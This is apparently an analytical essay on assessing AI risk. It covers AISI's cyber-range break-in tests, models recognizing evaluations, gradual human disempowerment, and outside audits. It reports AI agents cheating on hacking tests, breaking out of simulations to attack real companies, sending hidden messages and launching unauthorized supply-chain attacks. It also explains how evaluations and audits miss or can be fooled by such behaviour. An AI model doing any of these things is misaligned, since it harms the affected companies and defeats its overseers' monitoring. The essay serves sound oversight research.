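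Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in three parts (corporate, management and research), with protected internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated security software on the computers. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details. AISI gave it only the goal of taking control of the research part by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account.

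| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, a small and weakly defended one, and succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

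All three models faced the same network, so the contrast between their results is good evidence that something in the newer models had changed. Finding this did not require studying a real company. The test is also close to the red teaming Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They wanted it to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

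The results are much weaker evidence about defended networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that it disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The testers had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in a router also let the models pass as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in.

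Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this network. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed in all 12 only about 7 percent of the time. But more runs on one network cannot show how a model would do on others. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

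Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes the jump between models look less abrupt. The testing company compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges it rated Easy, from 15 to 30 percent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Zero Energy had a single goal that a model either reached or did not, and a test like that can make a large improvement look like a jump from complete failure to complete success.

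For an attacker using a commercial model, the chance of success depends roughly on three numbers multiplied together:

chance of a breach = *C* × *S* × *D*

*C* is the chance that the model gets through the network when nobody intervenes, *S* is the chance that the attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, and *D* is the chance that the defenders fail to stop the attack in time. AISI estimated only *C*, and only for one network, and found it close to 1 for both Astra models.

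If *C* were close to zero for every network, testing the model alone would be enough to rule out this danger, because the product would be close to zero whatever *S* and *D* are. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making one about hacking. The argument fails once a model becomes capable, because safety then depends on safeguards and defenders, which a test of *C* leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor candidate for the argument even though it never got through Zero Energy, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on it.

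OpenAI nevertheless treats the danger as a property of the model. Under its safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Because the definition of the level also refers to the targets, a model could lose the rating without changing if its targets became hard enough.

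The advice that followed the test was almost entirely about networks. Haigh told organizations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, fix known flaws within hours and keep watching for intruders. The test had shown the need for defenses outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. One of their examples no longer holds up well, though. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in finding software flaws automatically. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. People who download such models may be able to remove the safeguards, which would push *S* toward 1 and leave only the defenders to stop attacks.

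### What tools and computation add

A pre-release test examines a model as its developer or tester has set it up, but users can improve what it can do afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this makes such tests less useful over time. They divide **non-model gains** into three main kinds. Inference gains come from letting a model compute for longer on a task. Systems gains come from tools, better instructions and software that coordinates several agents. Asset gains come from things the original developer did not have, such as classified data or military hardware.

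These figures come from other researchers' work. A small Qwen model matched larger ones, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers found a better way to use extra computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Specialized data has produced improvements equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.

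The paper gives examples for tools but no figure. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign.

These striking cases show that large gains are possible, but not how common they are. Specialized data is also an awkward example of a gain that comes from outside the model. If a user trains a model further on such data, the model's parameters change, and the result is a new model that someone could test on its own.

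Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might be held less accountable if regulators shifted their attention to the companies that build on its models. However, the paper proposes adding to model tests rather than replacing them.

AISI has measured the effect of computation more systematically. Most tests limit how much computation an agent may use, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computation raised success rates by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. The gains were particularly large in hacking and programming.

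Zero Energy shows how much such a limit can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had stopped some runs at 10 million tokens in its April comparison of models on the easier network. The same limit on Zero Energy would have ended the median run after less than a seventh of its tokens. Even the fastest run, which cost about $50, would have used about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens might therefore have recorded no successes and honestly reported that the model could not break in.

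Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still limits what tools and computation can achieve. There is good evidence for this objection. AISI observed that extra computation rarely improved results until recently, because many older models lost track of long tasks, and The Decoder reports that newer models benefit more from it. Non-model gains therefore depend partly on the model. Goemans and colleagues reply that, as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results even if the best model still sets the upper limit.

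They also describe a question that some developers have begun to ask, and that is more useful than asking the most a model could ever do: what could someone with given resources get it to do in a given time? With $168, a day and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, a person could probably take over a network like Zero Energy from a similar starting point. That answer includes a budget, a system and a target as well as a model, and it would need updating whenever someone found a cheaper method.

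Some future models may also keep learning after release, so that their parameters change with use. A user could then deliberately make a safe model unsafe, or the model could gradually lose its safety training. Results from tests done before release would apply only to the earlier version of the model.

### When a model recognizes the test

Testers want to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. If the model can tell the difference, its behavior in a test may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *t* when it believes it is in a test and at a rate *r* when it believes the situation is real. Testers will then observe

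observed rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

A hypothetical model recognizes 90 percent of its tests as tests. It misbehaves in 1 percent of the tests it recognizes and 10 percent of the tests it doesn't, so its measured rate of misbehavior is 1.9 percent. If it always recognized real use as real, it would misbehave 10 percent of the time there, about five times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.9 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this gap.

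A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In the break-outs of 2026, models that thought they were in a simulation attacked real companies, and some might have behaved better if they had known the companies were real. Evidence that a model recognizes tests is therefore a reason to trust its test results less, but not to assume that it behaves worse outside tests.

Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed-off environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that an agent can learn a lot about its surroundings, but not that it would behave differently as a result. BCS's *Securing the age of AI* reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the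 NCSC, accepts that test environments inevitably differ from real operations.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of ability less than tests of conduct, at least when the model succeeds. A model that takes over Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. Testers also need to check how a model succeeded, since AISI found cheating in all of its hacking tests in July.

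More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognize, but they can also be more dangerous. An agent attacking a convincing copy of the internet needs only one open connection to attack the real one. Developers can rely less on such tests if they monitor models after release, which gives them evidence about real behavior, but by then real people are exposed to that behavior.

### Upstream and downstream

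An upstream assessment examines a general model before anyone knows everywhere it will be used, while a downstream assessment examines one particular use. Upstream assessment has the advantage that one test can serve everyone who builds on the model, and the developer can still change or withhold the model if the results are bad. Few customers could have built their own Zero Energy, even though a run on it costs less than many software subscriptions.

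The customer knows things that the developer does not. A hospital can reasonably rely on a developer's figures for how often a model gets drug doses wrong in general, but it has to find out for itself whether its doctors notice the mistakes. Amsterdam had to run a large pilot to find out that its welfare software failed in daily use, which is more than most small organizations could manage.

Goemans and colleagues doubt that most companies building on a model should have to run advanced safety tests, because most of their products add nothing dangerous. They would expect more of a company whose product, such as a coding assistant, is much more capable than the model inside it, but they admit that such companies are hard to find among so many. They also suggest that developers publish the purpose and limits of their own tests, so that customers know what is left to check. This would take little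 effort and would help businesses that cannot see their suppliers' files.

Treating a danger as downstream of the model can leave the wrong people to deal with it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenses outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. For instance, because any video might now be AI-generated, everyone has to learn new ways of judging whether footage is real. They think developers should morally bear some of this burden, since developers profit from the good uses, but see no legal way to make them. They also think people still believe that safety is a property of models partly because it would be convenient, as everyone would know whom to hold liable. Believing that safety is not a property of models is also convenient for developers who want to blame their customers.

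### A rule for sorting dangers

An assessor can often find where a danger comes from by changing one thing at a time. The assessor first replaces the model and keeps everything else the same. If the danger grows or shrinks, at least part of it comes from the model. In September, for example, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Next, the assessor keeps the model and changes its tools, budget, safeguards or fellow agents. Finally, the assessor keeps the whole AI system and changes who uses it, for what purpose and against what defenses.

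| Where to look | Sign | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The danger remains whatever the tools, users and place | Child sexual abuse material; memorized copyrighted text; frequent wrong answers about elections |
| The AI system | The danger changes with the tools, budget, safeguards or other agents | Break-ins that need tens of millions of tokens; agents that copy one another's cheating |
| The setting | The same output or action is harmful in one place and harmless in another | Phishing emails; homework; an attack on a network without its owner's permission |

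Many dangers belong in more than one row. Hacking belongs in all three, because the skill is largely in the model, the budget and many of the safeguards are in the system, and the permission and the defenders are in the setting. An assessor who finds a serious danger in the model can report it to the developer before examining the system and the setting. If the assessor finds nothing in the model, they should still examine the system and then the setting, unless the model is too weak to do the harm even with good tools and a large budget.

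## How people could lose influence without any attacker

An assessor can find where a harm comes from by changing a model, its tools or its users, but only if there is a harm to trace. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover. Every AI system involved might still pass its tests, do its job well and satisfy its owner.

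### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that rests on four premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.
2. AI removes that need by doing the same work better or more cheaply.
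3. Votes and consumer choice then weaken too. People who earn less have less to spend, and officials can more easily ignore voters whose work they can do without.
4. Losses in one domain speed losses in the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.

The paper concludes that people could lose influence over all three domains and be unable to get it back. None of its premises involves an AI that seeks power.

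David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discussed the argument with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks liberal democracy spread around the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, which includes the risk from sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment.

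The argument about culture is similar. In the past, a culture that led its members to stop working or having children would eventually have died out with them. If machines did the work and produced most of what people read and watched, such a culture could continue without its members.

### When a state stops living on wages

Suppose a state collects most of its tax from wages. AI companies then take over much of the work, the economy grows and the state's revenue doubles. The numbers in this table are invented.

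| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax from AI companies | 20 | 180 |
| Loss if half the workers strike | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Loss if the companies move half their business abroad | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

The government now has strong reasons to give AI companies the land, electricity and laws they ask for, and little reason to fear a strike. If it also replaces clerks, police officers and soldiers with AI, it no longer depends on people who might refuse an order.

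People without jobs would depend on payments from the state, and they would have plenty of time to campaign for more. Duvenaud thinks democracies can tolerate disruptive protest partly because most people have to go to work. He expects that if 30 or 40 percent of the population could block roads all day, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since the economy would no longer depend on it.

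This step in the argument is weak. A government facing millions of organized voters could give them what they want, and the state in the table has twice as much money to do it with. Duvenaud answers that governments compete with one another. A country that spends heavily on its citizens or insists on slow human oversight may fall behind one that does neither, so every party that wins office faces the same pressure. One of the main points his critics dispute is how strong that pressure would be.

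Duvenaud expects the early stages to feel pleasant. Goods and services would become cheaper, and politicians who took advice from AI might represent voters better than they do now. The danger would come later, when growth made land or energy scarce again. A family living comfortably on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same sunlight to run millions of digital minds. By then the family could no longer threaten to strike, and it might not have an effective vote.

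### Whether people's work really protected them

One objection is that institutions were never as well aligned with people as the first premise assumes. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government action on 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with wealthy people or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. Schools and news media may also have drifted toward what is easy to measure or profitable, long before AI could have caused it.

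Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They claim only that AI threatens the degree of alignment that exists, not that present institutions are just or give people everything they want. That answers the charge of complacency, but not the objection that voters and journalists may already be poor at noticing when institutions fail them. If they are, that undermines the paper's starting point but makes its conclusion more worrying, because the slide could start sooner and meet less resistance than the paper suggests.

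Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people's work and treated them atrociously. To protect themselves, workers must be able to withhold their work, which requires rights as well as usefulness. But rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. Pensioners vote, and they have working relatives who expect to retire one day. So votes and customs can protect people whose labor the state does not need, at least while they are a minority.

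Kulveit and colleagues use states that depend on oil revenue as evidence, and these are the closest existing comparison. Many are authoritarian, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, but most Norwegians also still work and pay tax. There has not yet been a democracy whose citizens kept their rights but lost nearly all their economic value, so the outcome is untested.

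### People who own the machines

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but doubts that people would lose their economic power as a result. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything AIs earn above that. He suggests that a state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a new payment each year.

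Kulveit replied that this makes people depend more on the state, because property rights are only as secure as the government that enforces them. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. This is a good reason to expect people to be more vulnerable, but it does not show that anyone would take their property.

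Duvenaud and Kulveit's favorite historical examples are less convincing. Duvenaud notes that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Both also cite British kings, who once ruled and are now figureheads. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. A reader of Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. That history looks more like open conflict than gradual disempowerment. The same reader acknowledged that some rulers gave way because commoners' writing had persuaded them, which is closer to what might happen if AI produced most of culture.

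Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to collect a small rent forever. But people could collect a comfortable rent and still have no influence over how society is run.

Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and the state would make one another worse for people. They start out serving people fairly well, so they might instead help one another continue to do so. People with money would buy culture they liked and reward politicians who protected them. Kulveit answers that this treats tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He notes that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than 10 million times richer. Davidson replies that Musk remains exceptionally powerful, so the ideas cannot have disempowered him much. The example shows that wealth does not protect people from influence,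 but Davidson is right that being influenced is not the same as losing control. The links between the domains could protect people's influence or erode it, and the paper does more to show that the links exist than to show which effect they would have.

### Misaligned AI or a powerful few

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument need AI to be at least somewhat misaligned, because truthful AI advisers would warn people that they were losing control, and people could then act. He also doubts that moderate misalignment would last for years. Reasonably well-aligned AIs could work on improving alignment, while badly misaligned ones would raise the more familiar danger of AI seeking power.

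The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It fails only if "aligned" means something far more ambitious, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. An AI that tells a minister what they like to hear may be aligned in the first sense, but it would be a poor source of warnings. Developers might also know how to build more truthful AI but not sell it because a less truthful product performs better or pleases more customers.

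Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AIs do not seek power, but they are subtly misaligned. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and help them get ahead of other people, so truthful ones lose sales. As people hand over more decisions, they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the view that AI deserves to inherit the world. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AIs that give them a tiny benefit and put more than 99 percent of resources toward the AIs' own ends. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thinks changes that large are unlikely.

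He considers it much more likely that some people would keep power while the rest lost it. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and that they could use AI to foresee their own loss of control and agree to prevent it. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved is about 10 times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought also warned that a small elite could gain control over global political and economic decisions. She thinks this could happen gradually as well as through a coup.

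Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control such institutions. He thinks a president or chief executive often serves the organization more than they control it. If a government's AIs served the state as an institution, its leaders might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. This second possibility is the concentration of power that Davidson predicts. The remaining disagreement is whether an institution could escape the control of all its leaders at once. Companies already do things that none of their managers would have chosen, but managers can still intervene when their own position is at stake.

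An ordinary citizen might feel much the same whether a ruler or company used AI to take power or people lost influence without any attacker, but the two outcomes call for different remedies. A legislature can limit what a ruler or company does with AI, and Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems so that no branch can dominate the others. These checks help less if all the branches are drifting in the same direction.

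### Collapse after many smaller failures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of a superintelligence. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could previously have survived.

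Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments cannot coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

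Kasirzadeh's perfect storm ends with a world that stops working, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could leave a rich and orderly world that no longer works for people. The perfect storm also has attackers, including the people behind the blackout. They matter less than they would in a decisive scenario, because society cannot recover from what they do due to the earlier damage.

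A simple model with invented figures shows why recovery is so important. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage to society each year, institutions repair a fraction *r* of the existing damage, and society collapses if the total reaches 50.

damage next year = (1 − *r*) × damage this year + 5

If institutions repair a quarter of the damage each year, the total settles at 20, and it would take a sudden shock of 30 to cause a collapse. If the repair rate then falls to 8 percent, damage reaches about 44 after 10 years. At that point a shock of 6 would be enough, and after 15 years society would collapse without any shock. The yearly harm from AI stays the same throughout, so an evaluator who looked only at new incidents would see nothing unusual.

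Kasirzadeh expects AI to weaken society's ability to repair damage, for instance by destroying trust. She answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic shows that damage can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since the world produced vaccines within a year and largely recovered.

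Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account for the people who would fight back. Jedlička objects that in their scenarios feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organizing. Before the most advanced AI arrives, opposition might grow powerful enough to redirect AI development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Countries would also react differently, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

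This correction is valuable but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, though they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so if AI removes that need, a strike like the writers' is likely to fail when people most want to use it. Sabotage and voting don't depend on employers needing workers, but the Luddites achieved little that lasted. Jedlička accepts that the world could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. The objection therefore weakens the claim that decline would be smooth more than the claim that people could lose influence.

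Davidson thinks people would have time to understand and respond to a slow decline, with AI to help them, so he sees little need to work on the problem now. In the model, waiting is safe only if institutions keep their ability to repair damage. Duvenaud wants to improve forecasting, government and coordination early, before people lose the power to insist on these improvements.

### Signs that AI is removing the need for people

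The claim that AI removes the need for people is the easiest of the four premises to test, but the amount of work handed to AI is poor evidence for it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the US military's targeting staff both handed a lot of work to AI, yet the department still needed people to review the requests that AI flagged, and the military still needed someone to check how the building in Minab was being used.

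A better measure would compare what an economy produces now (*Y*) with what it would produce if everyone stopped working (*Y*₀):

need for people = (*Y* − *Y*₀) / *Y*

The result is close to 1 today, because even highly automated industries would soon stop without staff. If AI and robots could keep 70 percent of production going on their own, it would be 0.3. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole economy, but several signs would indicate whether the number is rising or falling.

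| Sign | Supports the premise | Weakens the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of national income | It falls for years while output grows | It holds steady as AI use spreads |
| Wages for tasks AI can do | They fall toward the cost of running the AI | They rise because people direct or complete its work |
| Strikes | Services continue without the staff | Services soon stop |
| Human review of AI decisions | Removing it makes results no worse | Reviewers keep catching serious mistakes |

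No single sign would be enough. Labor's share can fall because a few companies dominate a market, and reviewers may approve everything because they trust the AI too much rather than because it is always right. The signs may also differ between occupations. If Timothy Lee is right that AI would need tens of millions of people to do physical work, those workers would keep considerable bargaining power while office workers lost theirs.

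People could also lose influence while employment stays high. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from fully autonomous AI. If such teams outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values. The study also warns that following an AI's advice is not in itself a loss of power. A patient who follows good medical advice is usually better able to do what they want.

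*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A government could test the second condition on a small scale by having an office work without its AI for a week. If the staff could no longer do the job, the office would have lost a way to regain influence, even if the AI had never made a mistake.

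### What remains of the external threat

If people lose influence in this way, the danger comes from inside society, through choices that make sense to each of the ministers, employers and customers who make them. Isolating an AI system would not help much, because an employer who switched it off would have good reason to buy another. Outside overseers could still be legally independent, but they might come to rely on the same AI companies and advisers as everyone else.

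Testing individual systems would still be useful. If Davidson is right that the danger depends on subtly misaligned AI, tests for flattery and misleading advice address one of its main causes. Gradual change could also make a sudden takeover easier, because an AI that turned against people would meet less resistance in a country that had already let it run the tax office and the army. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually and then either fail to align a powerful AI or face a much faster takeover.

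Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control over the development of the most advanced AI, and a network of bodies that watch how smaller harms add up across sectors, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Those bodies would need information that AI developers mostly do not have. Treasuries know where tax revenue comes from, employers know which jobs they could no longer fill with people, and courts know how often people succeed in overturning decisions made with AI.

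## What regulation and audits from outside can reach

Treasuries, employers and courts can observe AI's effects on a country, but AI companies hold most of the records that would explain how their systems behave. Outsiders can see those records only when a law, a contract or the company allows it. Even then, critics expect outside regulation to miss part of the problem because companies adapt to it, regulators depend on the companies, and the technology keeps changing.

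### Adaptation, dependence and change

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulators are wrong to see themselves as correcting a stable object from outside. Once a rule exists, companies plan around it, so it becomes part of the system it governs. A company may split a high-risk product into modules that each escape the rule, move a function to another country, or leave the risk with its customers. Its paperwork then improves, but the harm has only moved to where it is harder to see.

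Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer with $600 million in yearly AI revenue might fall below the revenue threshold by selling through a separate company, without changing its model.

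Lawmakers can close that gap by counting affiliated companies together. More generally, companies adapt only to rules that affect them, and the harm they move elsewhere may be smaller than the harm they started with. Paz argues mainly from the theory of complex systems, which cannot be used to measure how much harm moves. Paz still wants governments to regulate, but to simulate a rule before adopting it, watch how companies respond and then revise it. Inspectors can also make themselves harder to predict. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

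A more practical argument is that regulators and auditors depend on the AI companies they oversee. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. METR receives computing credits from companies it works with. Investigators may also need the companies' products, as METR and Redwood researchers did when they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

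Hatheway's remedy is a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from governments and philanthropists. That would be expensive, but checking a developer's claim usually takes far fewer people than building the model. AISI had the expertise to build the Zero Energy network itself, but it depended on OpenAI for access to the models it needed to run the test. The dependence on products is easier to reduce, since investigators can have rival companies' models read the same transcripts and can check a sample themselves.

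Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing. They would leave the work to private auditors and have governments set the standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones, as happens with company accounts. But private auditors who rely on AI companies for income have a conflict of interest.

The third difficulty is that an AI system may change soon after an audit. A developer can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model within a day. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance each week of a change large enough to make the audit out of date. The chance that the audit still describes the system after *n* weeks is 0.9ⁿ, which is 43 percent after eight weeks and less than half a percent after a year.

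Brundage and colleagues respond by matching the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts. Each report would state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when a condition failed. This works for changes that auditors know to watch for, but they could easily miss a new use that customers find for an unchanged product.

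### What an outsider can inspect

Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, so one audit point is a company's use of **computing power**. In *compute accounting*, an auditor compares what the chips could have done with what the company reports:

unexplained computation = capacity − idle time − training − experiments − service to customers

If a company's chips could do 1,000 units of work in a quarter and its records account for 950, it could have hidden a training run of up to 50 units. But if the measurements may be off by 5 percent, the auditor cannot tell a hidden run from a measurement error. This comparison also leaves out chips that the company rented secretly, and it doesn't measure what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues consider the method technically difficult, and they expect auditors to take computing figures largely on trust in all but the most thorough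 audits.

**Training records** show what a developer rewarded a model for doing. Someone who had read Anthropic's records before it released Claude Mythos 5 could have seen that the company had removed the exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. They might not have realized that this was a mistake, because the records describe the training, not what the model learned from it. Auditors may also see only a sample. If 5 of 1,000 training logs contain a problem and an auditor reads 50 at random, there is a 77 percent chance that the sample will include none of the 5.

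To test **the model** itself, auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read the outputs. With deeper access, they can study its internal workings or train it further to see what abilities emerge. Such tests are better at revealing what a model can do than at predicting how it will behave outside the test. Auditors also have to check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They can do this by recording statistical patterns in its outputs and looking for the same patterns in the product.

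An auditor can test a company's safeguards by running the system with its filters on and off. The difference shows how much protection the filters provide, and the run without them shows what could happen if they failed. The results do not cover attacks the testers never tried, or versions the company built with different safeguards for a particular customer. The measured protection also does not apply to a thief who copies the model's parameters, because the thief can run the model without the filters.

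Company procedures determine whether a worrying test result changes anything. Auditors can read release checklists and records of decisions, then ask staff in several departments whether the company follows its procedures. In OpenAI's case, they might have asked who approved the July 7 restart of the experiments and what that person knew about the agents' hidden messages. Such inquiries work poorly if managers made the decision in an unrecorded conversation or if employees are afraid to speak. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker had checked too much of its own work, as a warning that commercial pressure can weaken safety procedures.

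**Records of use** can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A developer's logs might include every prediction but not which patients developed sepsis, so an auditor would also need the hospital's records. Open-weight models that people run on their own computers may leave no central record.

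**Incident reports** show outsiders what has already gone wrong, and reports of near misses can help them anticipate something worse. But these reports cover only what somebody noticed. Anthropic reported three break-outs in July and found a fourth in August. A company that searches its records carefully will tend to report more incidents than a careless one, so a regulator who compares companies by the number of reports may punish the more careful one. Knowing how many test runs each company had searched, and how thoroughly, would help the regulator compare them.

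### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor is rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
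|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything concealed | $300,000–$600,000 |
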